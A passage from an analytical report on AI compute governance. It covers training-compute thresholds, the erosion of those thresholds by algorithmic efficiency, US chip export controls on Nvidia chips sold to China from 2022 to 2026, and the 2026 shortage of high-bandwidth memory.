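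The measurement may also be flawed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score nearly the same, although almost three years separate them. Between those models OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If the new tokenizer cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and the loss per token rises even if the model is just as good. It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, partly because recent models train on more code and the test consists of code. Ivanov found that his results hardly changed when he used web text instead, which weakens that worry. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artefact but grants that OpenAI's test sample was small.

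OpenAI's chart plots loss against the date, and Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall in loss came from using more operations and how much from using them more efficiently. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz thinks that efficiency gains, more than growth in compute, account for a very large part of the recent speed-up in AI research.

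Anthropic responded with its own curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll, he reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised Anthropic's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index while hardly changing the loss. Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's data, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test texts, so their figures cannot be compared directly.

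The benchmark indices show no sudden change in early 2026. Three METR researchers suggested a reason in a note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises and METR describes as less reviewed than its reports. Models differ in how well they turn extra output tokens into better answers, and OpenAI's models became much better at this while their loss stayed flat. Scores could therefore climb steadily both while loss was flat and while it was falling. If that is right, the efficiency of pretraining and the efficiency of everything after it can change independently for years, and an estimate that tracks only one of them will be too high at some times and too low at others.

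### Frontier models below the American line

On the day Kaplan's post appeared, his colleague Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had pushed the frontier of capabilities, had used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many had used considerably less. The total includes reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), another LessWrong post.

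A Claude model below that line is not a frontier model under the definitions in California, New York and Illinois, however capable it is. McCandlish gave no figures for individual models and did not say how he counted operations, so it is unclear, for example, whether his totals include the computation used to generate synthetic training text, which the EU counts. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that "most" allows for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26 operations, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. In that case Anthropic is still a frontier developer under the state laws, and the gap in coverage concerns its mid-sized models.

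The statement also shows how loosely outsiders had been guessing. Nesov had estimated that Anthropic trained the Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens of text for each of them, and the training formula then gives

6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (120 × 6.5 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^26

He now guesses 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, which gives about 7 × 10^25. One assumption fell by half and the other by less than a third, but the total fell to a quarter because the formula uses the number of parameters twice. A regulator relying on outside estimates would have put these models on the wrong side of the American threshold.

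backslashN sees bad news in the statement for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. If 10^26 FLOP is enough for a model near the frontier, 30,000 H100s can train one, and clusters of that size are much easier to hide than the ones these proposals had in mind. Nesov thinks the answer depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. Suppose Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the methods that Anthropic found afterwards are worth a factor of three in effective compute. Training a model as good as Fable 5.0 would then take 10^26 FLOP, exactly the American threshold, and matching the later Fable 5.2 would take more. Both numbers are Nesov's guesses. Another threefold gain would put Fable 5.0's level well below the line.

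### Does the count still rank models?

Defenders of the operation count can reply that better algorithms also help the largest developers, so a laboratory with ten times the chips of its rivals still trains the best model. If every developer were equally efficient at a given moment, effective compute would be the operation count times a constant, and models would rank in the same order by either measure.

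Comparing models by training compute works when they are about the same age but fails across longer gaps. Grok 3 took perhaps 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If efficiency triples each year, a developer working eighteen months later gets the same effective compute from less than 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The newer model would then fall under the American threshold despite being as capable as Grok 3, which used three times the threshold amount. For two models released within six months of each other, the same rate changes the comparison by at most a factor of about 1.7, which is small next to the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds.

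Developers differ in efficiency, though. If Grok 3 did make up for weak algorithms with extra compute, its operation count overstated its capability rank even among models from the same year. McCandlish's statement may point to similar differences in 2026, but OpenAI and Google have published no totals to compare with Anthropic's.

A good ranking also protects people only if the danger comes from whichever models are currently the best. A model with a particular dangerous ability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, is just as dangerous when better models exist. Barnett is concerned with this second case. Rising efficiency forces the threshold down and eventually makes it possible to train a dangerous model on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. He considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

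Lowering the threshold would bring small developers into scope faster than cheaper chips already do. Legislators would have to divide the threshold by three every year to keep it tied to a fixed level of capability, assuming the slowest estimated rate of progress. Because chips are also getting cheaper, the price of a training run at the threshold would fall about fourfold a year.

### Finding better algorithms also takes compute

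Before anyone can use a new method, researchers have to test it on chips. If the tests need a lot of compute, limits on compute would also slow efficiency gains, and a threshold would go out of date more slowly.

Barnett tested this on past discoveries. He listed 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For the paper that introduced each one, he estimated the total number of operations in the experiments and the combined speed of the chips that ran them. Four of his examples show the range of these estimates.

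| Innovation | What it does | Operations in the experiments (FLOP) | Speed of the chips (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Cuts text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer (2017) | The basic design of current language models | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads the memory needs of training over many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Does the attention step with less reading of memory | 6 × 10^20 | 2,540 |

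The experiments behind the transformer used 2.5 million times fewer operations than the American threshold. One H100 at 40% utilisation could repeat them in 28 hours. ZeRO's inventors needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s but almost no operations, because ZeRO does not change the result of the arithmetic and they only had to show that it ran. Nine of the 36 innovations were like this, and a cap on total operations would not restrict them. Several of them ease limits on memory and on the links between chips, which the training formula leaves out.

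Barnett found that limiting each project to the operations OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would have ruled out about half of the 36, as would limiting each to eight H100s. He concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

These estimates could be wrong in either direction. The papers report only successful experiments, and confirming that a method still works at scale often takes much larger runs. Closed laboratories may also have made discoveries that needed far more compute. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would save compute by running smaller tests and stopping unpromising ones early. Scarcity can also lead them to different ideas. DeepSeek, for example, devised several ways of saving memory while working with restricted chips.

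Among innovations that used more than negligible FLOP, the operations used grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and hardware speed by a factor of 2.1. If that continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might begin to slow innovation, although it would be 10 to 100 times below what developers used for frontier models in 2025.

AI systems that do research may change this relationship. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that AI's contribution has already roughly doubled the speed of AI research without a shortage of compute for experiments holding it back. Davidson takes this as evidence against the strongest claims that compute is the bottleneck, but thinks a shortage could still appear later. Some algorithms may also show benefits only in very large training runs, so a laboratory that could not run anything larger than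 before would never find them.

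## What do chip export controls show about which hardware limits bind?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips count as advanced, and it has changed its test several times. Nvidia usually responded by lowering the specification that BIS had named and leaving the rest of the chip unchanged, and Chinese developers then trained and ran models on the modified chips. If lowering a specification barely slowed them, it was probably not their main limit.

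The evidence is messy, because Chinese companies also stockpiled chips, smuggled them and rented them abroad. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the controls assume that someone can check where a chip ends up, and that buyers cannot pool weaker chips or reach stronger ones through the cloud. The controls themselves do not make either assumption true.

### October 2022: arithmetic and links

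BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted chips that were both fast at arithmetic and well connected to other chips. A chip needed a licence if it met two conditions, which Del Sozzo and colleagues summarise as a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and links carrying at least 600 gigabytes per second in total. They give the formula for TPP as

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulates per second (in trillions) × bits per number

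The formula has a factor of 2 because a multiply-accumulate is two operations, a multiplication and an addition. An H100 does 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The older A100 has a TPP of 4,992, just above the threshold. If a chip's TPP varies with number length, the highest value counts.

The licensing test did not count memory speed. ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) reproduces the wording on links, which covered traffic to and from chips "other than volatile memories". The speed at which a chip could read its own high-bandwidth memory therefore had no effect on whether it needed a licence.

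The controls applied only to chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could comply by slowing the links between chips. It cut link bandwidth from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second to turn the A100 into the A800, and from 900 to 400 to turn the H100 into the H800. Both new chips kept their full speed on the low-precision number formats used in AI.

Slower links between chips lengthen a training run more when the chips spend more of their time waiting for one another. If chips in a run on H100s calculate for 90% of the time and wait on these links for the other 10%, the same run on H800s takes 12.5% longer, because the waiting takes 2.25 times as long. If Nvidia had instead kept the links and cut the arithmetic speed to 15% of the H100's, as it later did with another chip, the run would have taken about six times as long.

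### DeepSeek-V3: a large model on slower links

The best public test of the H800 is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. According to its technical report, pretraining took 2.66 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 54 days. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

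Each chip therefore averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 35% of its 16-bit peak, which is within the usual range for large training runs on chips with full-speed links. The true utilisation was somewhat lower because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit, where the chip's peak is twice as high.

A mixture-of-experts model requires less arithmetic but more communication, because the experts that a token needs may be on other chips. DeepSeek did a good deal of engineering to handle this traffic. It limited each token to experts on at most four servers, so that most of the data could travel between servers once and then spread over the faster links inside each one. It also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on every chip to manage communication, and scheduled the work so that chips could compute on one batch of text while sending the results of another.

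Other choices, such as the 8-bit numbers and the compressed key-value cache, saved memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the techniques for splitting up the work as a way to compensate for the H800's limited bandwidth.

DeepSeek-V3 shows that slower links did not stop a skilled team from training a strong model at ordinary efficiency, though the team had to give up 15% of each chip's processing units and spend a lot of programming time. The result doesn't show how weaker arithmetic would affect training, since an H800 calculates as fast as an H100. It also doesn't show what would happen with 100,000 chips, where there is far more traffic to schedule. The chip-hours and the often-quoted cost of under $6 million cover only the final run, not the research and smaller experiments before it.

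Export controls gave DeepSeek a reason to economise on everything, including training operations, which pushed a near-frontier model further below the European compute threshold. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks with about one-eleventh of the training FLOP. Llama is above the threshold, and V3 is a factor of three below it. However, other developers were finding similar savings without pressure from export controls.

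### October 2023: TPP and performance density

A year later BIS dropped the condition on links, explaining in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside the first rule could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". BIS had in effect concluded, more than a year before V3, that slower links were not much of a handicap.

The new test used TPP together with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its TPP was 4,800 or more, or if it was at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more. A lower tier covered two further groups:

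- chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

For chips in the lower tier, an exporter could notify BIS and ship if the government raised no objection within 25 days.

The density threshold was meant to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. Suppose Nvidia had cut the H100's design into quarters. Each piece would have had a TPP of about 4,000, under the main threshold, and four of them wired together would have matched the original. But each piece would have had the same density as the full chip, about 19, so it would still have needed a licence.

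The A800 and H800 failed the new test on TPP alone. Nvidia replaced them with the H20, which uses a full-sized H100 die with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled. Its TPP is about 2,370, just under the 2,400 threshold, and its 814-square-millimetre die brings its density to 2.9, just under the 3.2 threshold. Because BIS no longer restricted link speed, Nvidia restored the links to full speed. It also gave the H20 more and faster memory than the H100. The table also includes the H200, discussed below.

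| | H100 | H800 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, 16-bit (trillion FLOP/s) | 990 | 990 | 148 | 990 |
| TPP | 15,800 | 15,800 | 2,370 | 15,800 |
| Links to nearby chips (gigabytes/s) | 900 | 400 | 900 | 900 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 80 | 96 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes/s) | 3.35 | 3.35 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Operations per byte needed to reach peak | 296 | 296 | 37 | 206 |

### What the H20 could do

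The H20 is a poor chip for pretraining. The last row of the table means that almost any large matrix multiplication keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, so the extra memory bandwidth goes unused. At 40% utilisation, 30,000 H20s would need about 65 days to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while the same number of H100s would need under ten.

Tencent pretrained a large model on H20s. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) found the chips named in the public files of Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model released in November 2024. Tencent used 16-bit arithmetic and a software library that spreads the parameters, gradients and optimiser states over many chips. It reports 52 billion active parameters and 7 trillion training tokens, which implies about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, that would take about 10 million H20-hours, compared with 1.5 million H100-hours.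 So the H20 was good enough to train a model with two-thirds as many operations as DeepSeek-V3, provided Tencent could get nearly seven times as many chips as it would have needed with H100s to finish in the same time.

In decode, when the model writes its response, the H20 however outperforms the H100. Serving one user from a 70-gigabyte model, an H20 can write at most 57 tokens per second and an H100 at most 48. With conversations of 4,000 tokens, the H20 has room for 19 users and the H100 for 7, giving total outputs of about 800 and 295 tokens per second. This comparison favors the H20 because the model nearly fills the H100's memory, and because 800 tokens per second would use three-quarters of the H20's 16-bit peak, a share that real software seldom reaches. The difference would shrink across many chips. The H20 would also take nearly seven times as long to read a prompt. Still, it roughly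 equals the H100 at decode with 15% of the TPP.

Reinforcement learning falls between pretraining and inference. In the INTELLECT-3 run, 352 H200s generated attempts and 128 updated the model. If memory bandwidth alone set the speed of generation and arithmetic alone set the speed of updates, the same work would take about 420 H20s for generation and 860 for updates, or 2.7 times as many chips in total. This assumption favors the H20. For pretraining, the ratio is 6.7. As developers spend more of their training budget on reinforcement learning, a limit on arithmetic constrains them less and memory matters more.

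### 2024 and 2025: memory enters the rules

BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls*. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, a stack of this memory needs a licence if its memory bandwidth density exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of package. In practice, this generally allows HBM2, an eight-year-old standard, and restricts every later version.

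The rule covered memory sold on its own but not memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20 unchanged. Chinese cloud companies could therefore buy 96 gigabytes of modern memory attached to a deliberately slow processor, even though Chinese chip designers could not buy modern memory stacks. The packaged chip was the better purchase anyway for a company that mainly wanted to serve models.

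In April 2025 the government put the H20 under export control by sending Nvidia a letter rather than publishing a new rule. According to Nvidia's securities filing, exports to China now required a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The criteria did not include TPP. By then reasoning models had made decode a large part of both training and use, and the government was treating the H20 as dangerous because of its memory and interconnect bandwidth, which the 2023 test ignored.

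Reuters reported the next month that Nvidia was preparing a cheaper chip for China with ordinary graphics memory in place of HBM. It cited an analysts' estimate that the new limit on memory bandwidth was 1.7 to 1.8 trillion bytes per second, less than half of what the H20 delivers. That summer the US government agreed to license the H20 after all. In December 2025 it went much further and approved sales of the H200 to selected Chinese customers, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

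### January 2026: memory bandwidth beside TPP

BIS set the formal terms a few weeks later in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then, it had by default refused licences for chips like these. It now considers applications case by case, provided the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is the ordinary type of computer memory, and HBM is a stacked form of it.

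BIS gave the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The limits look as if they were set to fit the MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000.

The definitions are more careful than those of 2022. Bandwidth to graphics memory counts the same as bandwidth to HBM, so exporters cannot avoid the limit by changing the type of memory. All traffic between the chip and its memory must be counted in either the DRAM figure or the interconnect figure, wherever the memory sits. Exporters must also report the interconnect bandwidth and the memory capacity, and a laboratory in the United States must test samples to confirm all four numbers. But BIS set limits only for TPP and memory bandwidth, so a chip with an enormous amount of memory at moderate speed would qualify.

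The rules also limit quantity. The combined TPP of a given product shipped to China may be no more than half the combined TPP of that product shipped to US customers. Earlier rules tried to restrict how good each chip was, so a buyer could make up for weak chips by buying more.

The rule loosened controls, so it is weak evidence about whether a cap on memory bandwidth would work. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's arithmetic throughput but only 20% more memory bandwidth, so access to it helps pretraining far more than decode. Del Sozzo and colleagues measured how far the best chip Nvidia could export to China trailed its best chip overall. The gap in TPP was 3.54-fold under the 2022 rule and reached 23.6-fold under the tighter rules, when the H20 was the best chip available. The H200 brings the gap back to 3.54-fold because it has the same TPP as the H800, which Nvidia could export under the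 2022 rule. A Chinese buyer can now get about twice as much TPP for the same money as before.

These gaps probably overstate the disadvantage in training. TPP is calculated at whichever number length gives the highest result. For Nvidia's B300 that is 4-bit, and few developers train in 4-bit. Measured in 8-bit, the B300's TPP would be about 2.4 times the H200's. The study also notes that the 2025 chip controls did not account for memory size or bandwidth, which it calls particularly relevant for AI.

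### November 2026: renting instead of buying

A Chinese company could use these chips without owning them. In 2023, BIS noted that Chinese firms were using data centres outside China and asked cloud companies for comment on possible rules. In guidance of May 2026, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that the licence requirement depends on where a buyer is headquartered, so a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence too. The requirement still did not cover Chinese companies' use of chips that someone else owns.

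Chinese companies have gained access to large numbers of AI chips abroad. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes how TikTok's parent company reached those chips through a Singaporean subsidiary and a Norwegian data centre owned by Nscale, a British cloud company. The subsidiary provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* (Downing, 2026) reports a far bigger deal in October 2026. Tencent is reportedly renting the chips in Southeast Asia for five years, which works out at about $1.60 per chip-hour. Neither Tencent nor Oracle has said which chips they are.

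The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to keep remote access to foreign data centres from undermining the limits on physical shipments (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing, meaning more than 12 million TPP in total, to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule counts linked data centres together, and it also applies when an owner later switches existing chips to this use. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

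The line of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s. DeepSeek's cluster for V3 would have come to 32 million TPP, and ByteDance's B200s in Norway to at least 72 million. If Tencent's 100,000 chips were H100s, they would total 130 times the line. A cluster at the line, running at 40% utilisation, would need a little over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The line is much lower than the cluster-reporting threshold in President Biden's order, and splitting chips between linked sites does not avoid it.

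BIS measured these data centres by TPP alone, which is odd after two years of attention to memory. Twelve million TPP would allow 760 H100s or about 5,100 chips built like the H20, which would have eight times the combined memory bandwidth. TPP rates the two clusters as equal, which is right for pretraining, but the H20-type cluster could generate several times as much text. The rule also leaves out sales of HBM on its own, which BIS already controls separately.

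### How far behind are Chinese models?

After four years of controls, the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best closed American models by months. Sebastian Raschka calculated on 3 December 2026, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind on the benchmarks of Artificial Analysis. In October Epoch AI put the lag of open models in cybersecurity at six to seven months, so the estimate can double depending on the test. Both comparisons leave out the stronger models that American laboratories have not released.

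By a rough calculation, Chinese developers' lag is shorter than the hardware gap alone would predict. If the compute needed to match an existing model falls 16-fold a year, Scher's median estimate, a developer with a 23.6-fold compute disadvantage would trail by about 14 months. A lag of three to seven months corresponds to only a two- to fivefold disadvantage. So either Chinese developers had far more compute than the difference between an H20 and a B300 suggests, or they were catching up by methods that need less compute, such as distillation. Probably both are true, since they bought more chips, rented better ones, and learned from American models.

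In November 2026 The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. A company's lag is widest just before a release, so six more months between releases could lengthen Moonshot's maximum lag by as much as six months. The forecast comes from people close to a company that wants to keep its access, and they made it before anyone knew how strictly BIS would apply the rule.

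### Are controls on hardware futile?

Gupta and colleagues think BIS cannot succeed by banning one chip after another, because Chinese firms stockpile before each deadline, buy on the black market, rent chips abroad, and improve their software faster than the rules can change. They searched Tencent's published code for signs of which chips it used. One communication library ruled out AMD's chips, a 16-bit number format ruled out Nvidia's older generations, and a method of moving data directly between chips ruled out gaming cards. From the code alone, they could not tell whether the chips were export-controlled A100s or legal H20s, though Tencent's own papers for other models named A100s and H100s.

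Part of their case, however, rests on the mistaken claim that the H20 offers three-quarters of the H100's performance. Its arithmetic is about 15% as fast. With the right figure, Hunyuan-Large looks more like an expensive way around the chip controls than proof that they failed. Their argument about memory holds up better. They wrote in 2024 that a chip with more memory can be worth more to a developer than one with faster cores, and this has been true of the H20 for running models.

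The main reply is that American companies can use the same software methods, so a team with a seventh of the arithmetic capacity of an equally skilled team is still behind. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. A $7 billion rental contract suggests that Tencent is also short of advanced chips.

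Chinese chips do not yet fill the gap left by export controls. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese firms such as Huawei had production capacity equal to about 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025, and that this share would fall to 2.2% by 2027. They still doubt that controls can maintain a gap for long. They point to Britain, which tried to keep its textile machinery from reaching the United States and continental Europe during the industrial revolution and gave up in the mid-nineteenth century.

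Gupta and colleagues are right that no limit on a single specification has kept a particular level of capability out of reach. When BIS restricted the bandwidth between chips, DeepSeek programmed around the limit. When it restricted arithmetic performance, buyers could still get a good chip for running models. But this evidence comes mostly from training runs of a few times 10^24 FLOP, which a determined company could carry out with second-rate chips. It doesn't show that anyone could do the same for a run a hundred times larger. The rules that limit total computing are the most likely to test that, and they are also the newest. The 50% cap dates from January 2026, and the remote-access rule is less than three weeks old.

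## Does the supply of high-bandwidth memory limit who can build and run advanced models?

Export rules limit which chips Chinese companies may buy, and all buyers are limited by how many AI chips the world can make. In 2026, that number depended mainly on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Training and inference draw on the same supply because nearly every leading AI chip comes with HBM attached.

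### How HBM is made and joined to a chip

To make HBM, a manufacturer prints circuits for ordinary memory (DRAM) on a silicon wafer, cuts the wafer into dies, and stacks 8 or 12 of them. SK hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), a share-offering document from the South Korean market leader, describes how vertical electrodes carry data between the layers through microscopic holes in each die. SK hynix then fills the gaps between the dies with a liquid that hardens, protects the circuits and helps heat escape.

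The finished stacks sit beside the processor on an interposer, a thin silicon sheet whose short wires allow a very wide connection. An HBM3 stack has 1,024 data lines, compared with 64 for an ordinary memory module. The H100's five stacks together deliver 3.35 trillion bytes per second. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does most of the work of assembling stacks and processors this way, using a process it calls CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

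Stacking also makes HBM hard to manufacture, because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer had a 98% chance of surviving, 85% of 8-layer stacks would work but only 78% of 12-layer stacks. These odds are illustrative, and manufacturers keep the real ones secret.

SK hynix took 56.4% of worldwide HBM revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to its filing. Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all the rest.

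### Why output is slow to expand

Micron told investors in June that a gigabyte of HBM uses more than three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, and that the ratio is rising with each generation (S&P Global, 2026). A maker that switches a production line from ordinary DRAM to HBM therefore gets less than a third as many gigabytes from it.

New memory production lines take years to build. SK hynix began building a plant at Yongin in February 2025 and expects to open its first cleanroom in early 2027 and its last at the end of 2030. It announced a packaging plant in Indiana in December 2024 and expects it to start operating in the second half of 2028. The machines come from a few suppliers in the Netherlands, the United States and Japan, and can take more than a year to arrive when demand is high. SK hynix aims to double its wafer capacity within five years, which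 is about 15% a year. The research firm Gartner, which the filing cites, expects HBM revenue to grow about 60% a year, from $33 billion in 2025 to $86 billion in 2027. Part of that growth would come from higher prices, and makers can also fit more memory on each wafer, but the forecast revenue growth is still much faster than the planned growth in wafer capacity.

Memory makers also have reason to be careful about adding capacity. Plants ordered during booms have often opened during downturns, and SK hynix lost 9.1 trillion won in 2023 after the last glut. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, raises the possibility of overcapacity this time too.

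### Supply and price in 2026

Micron said in December 2025 that it had already agreed the price and volume of all the HBM it would make in 2026. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that by October 2026, SK hynix had long-term contracts covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and that the company warned the shortage could last through 2030. *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026), a company blog post on the same results, adds that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as SK hynix could ship. Its title slightly overstates the sales, because the figure for 2029 includes deals still under negotiation.

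Memory makers benefit when supply appears scarce, but their profits support their claims that it is. SK hynix kept 80% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit. Micron's gross margin reached 87%, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026), and Micron expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 and 2028.

Gartner put the 2025 price of HBM at more than five times that of ordinary DRAM per gigabyte. Since HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte, a wafer of HBM earned roughly 1.7 times as much as a wafer of ordinary memory. In 2026 ordinary memory probably became the more lucrative use of a wafer. Gartner forecast in March that ordinary DRAM would cost about three times as much in the second quarter as a year earlier. HBM prices would have needed to rise by about 80% to earn as much per wafer, and Micron had fixed its HBM prices for the year before most of the increase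 in DRAM prices. If the forecast was right, the shortage of ordinary memory gave makers a reason not to convert more lines to HBM until they could sign new contracts.

Chip designers are adapting to the shortage. According to Nexithon Technologies, Nvidia cut the memory bandwidth of its new Vera Rubin system by 13% so that more of the memory makers' output would meet the specification. Such a cut lowers the maximum decode speed by 13% but leaves peak FLOP/s unchanged.

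### Memory, packaging, logic or power?

AI chips need three scarce components: high-bandwidth memory (HBM), processor dies (which the industry calls logic), and the advanced packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's 2025 supply of each went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. It multiplied estimated chip sales by the components in each chip, allowing for the two to four months between using a component and shipping the chip. Somala (2026), in *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, broke down the same four companies' component spending.

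| Component | Share of 2025 world supply used by the four designers | Share of component cost, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | over 90% | 63% |
| Advanced packaging | over 90% | 15% |
| Advanced logic | about 12% | about 13% |

Auxiliary parts make up the remaining 9% of the cost. HBM's share was 52% at the start of 2024 and has risen partly because each chip now has more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the H200.

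Logic was the easiest of the three components to get, because phone and computer makers use most of it and an AI chip designer can outbid them. Packaging was the tightest limit in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC expanded its CoWoS packaging capacity from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. As packaging loosened, HBM became the bottleneck, and Epoch AI expects it to remain so through 2027. Cortex Advisory's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* (2026) cites a projection that TSMC's packaging shortfall would narrow from about 20% to 10% during 2026. Micron and SK hynix, by contrast, expect their memory shortages to last for years. Logic supply may tighten next, as Nvidia moves to TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process.

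Power limits a later step, the installation of finished chips. Patel and Singh cite the International Energy Agency's projection that data centres' electricity use will roughly double between 2025 and 2030, from 485 to 950 terawatt-hours a year. That is about 14% a year, far slower than growth in chip output, so power could well become the tighter limit. Investors already worry about delays in building data centres, which partly explains why SK hynix's shares had fallen by half from their mid-year peak by late October. But a company with spare power in 2026 still had to find chips, and the agency expects the HBM shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. HBM therefore seems to be the main limit this year, at least on the number of chips made.

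### China

China was a major buyer of HBM until the United States restricted sales in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to Chinese customers that month, for about $1.4 billion. Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, carries eight stacks, so the shipment could have supplied at most 875,000 chips. The true number is lower, because other Chinese firms bought some of the memory and some chips fail in assembly.

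Huawei cannot use the HBM inside licensed Nvidia chips, so for its own processors it needs the stockpile or a domestic source. CXMT, a Chinese company, is now one of SK hynix's main competitors in DRAM, although the three largest makers still take more than 90% of DRAM revenue. CXMT has been working on HBM, and Huawei announced in September 2025 that its next chips would use HBM of its own design. The volume of domestic HBM output is the biggest unknown in estimates of China's chip production. A million usable stacks a year would supply 125,000 chips of the 910C's design.

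A shrinking stockpile would help explain why Chinese chip production may fall further behind Nvidia's by 2027, but so would Nvidia's own growth.

Even so, the stock from that one month would be enough for a training run above the American threshold. Huawei's 910C peaks at about 800 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, about 38,000 of them would reach 10^26 FLOP in 96 days, the same time 30,000 H100s would take. They would contain about 300,000 stacks, or 4% of Samsung's December shipment. At half that utilisation, the run would need twice as many chips and 8% of the shipment.

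### One training run against a year's output

The same calculation for the whole world gives a much smaller share. The 30,000 H100s contain 150,000 stacks of HBM. Samsung's sales to China work out at about $200 a stack. Newer memory costs more, so suppose $400:

150,000 × $400 = $60 million

Micron put the world HBM market at $35 billion in 2025. The memory for a 10^26 FLOP run is therefore about 0.17% of a year's output, or 15 hours of sales. The run also needs that memory for only 96 days, after which the developer can reuse the chips.

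So a worldwide shortage mostly makes chips more expensive and doesn't stop a well-funded developer from training a model at this scale. At $1.60 per chip-hour, about what Tencent is reportedly paying Oracle, the run would cost around $110 million. If components make up a quarter of a chip's selling price, HBM accounts for about 16% of that price, and doubling the cost of HBM would make the chip about 16% more expensive. A developer that can spend $110 million on one run can probably afford the increase.

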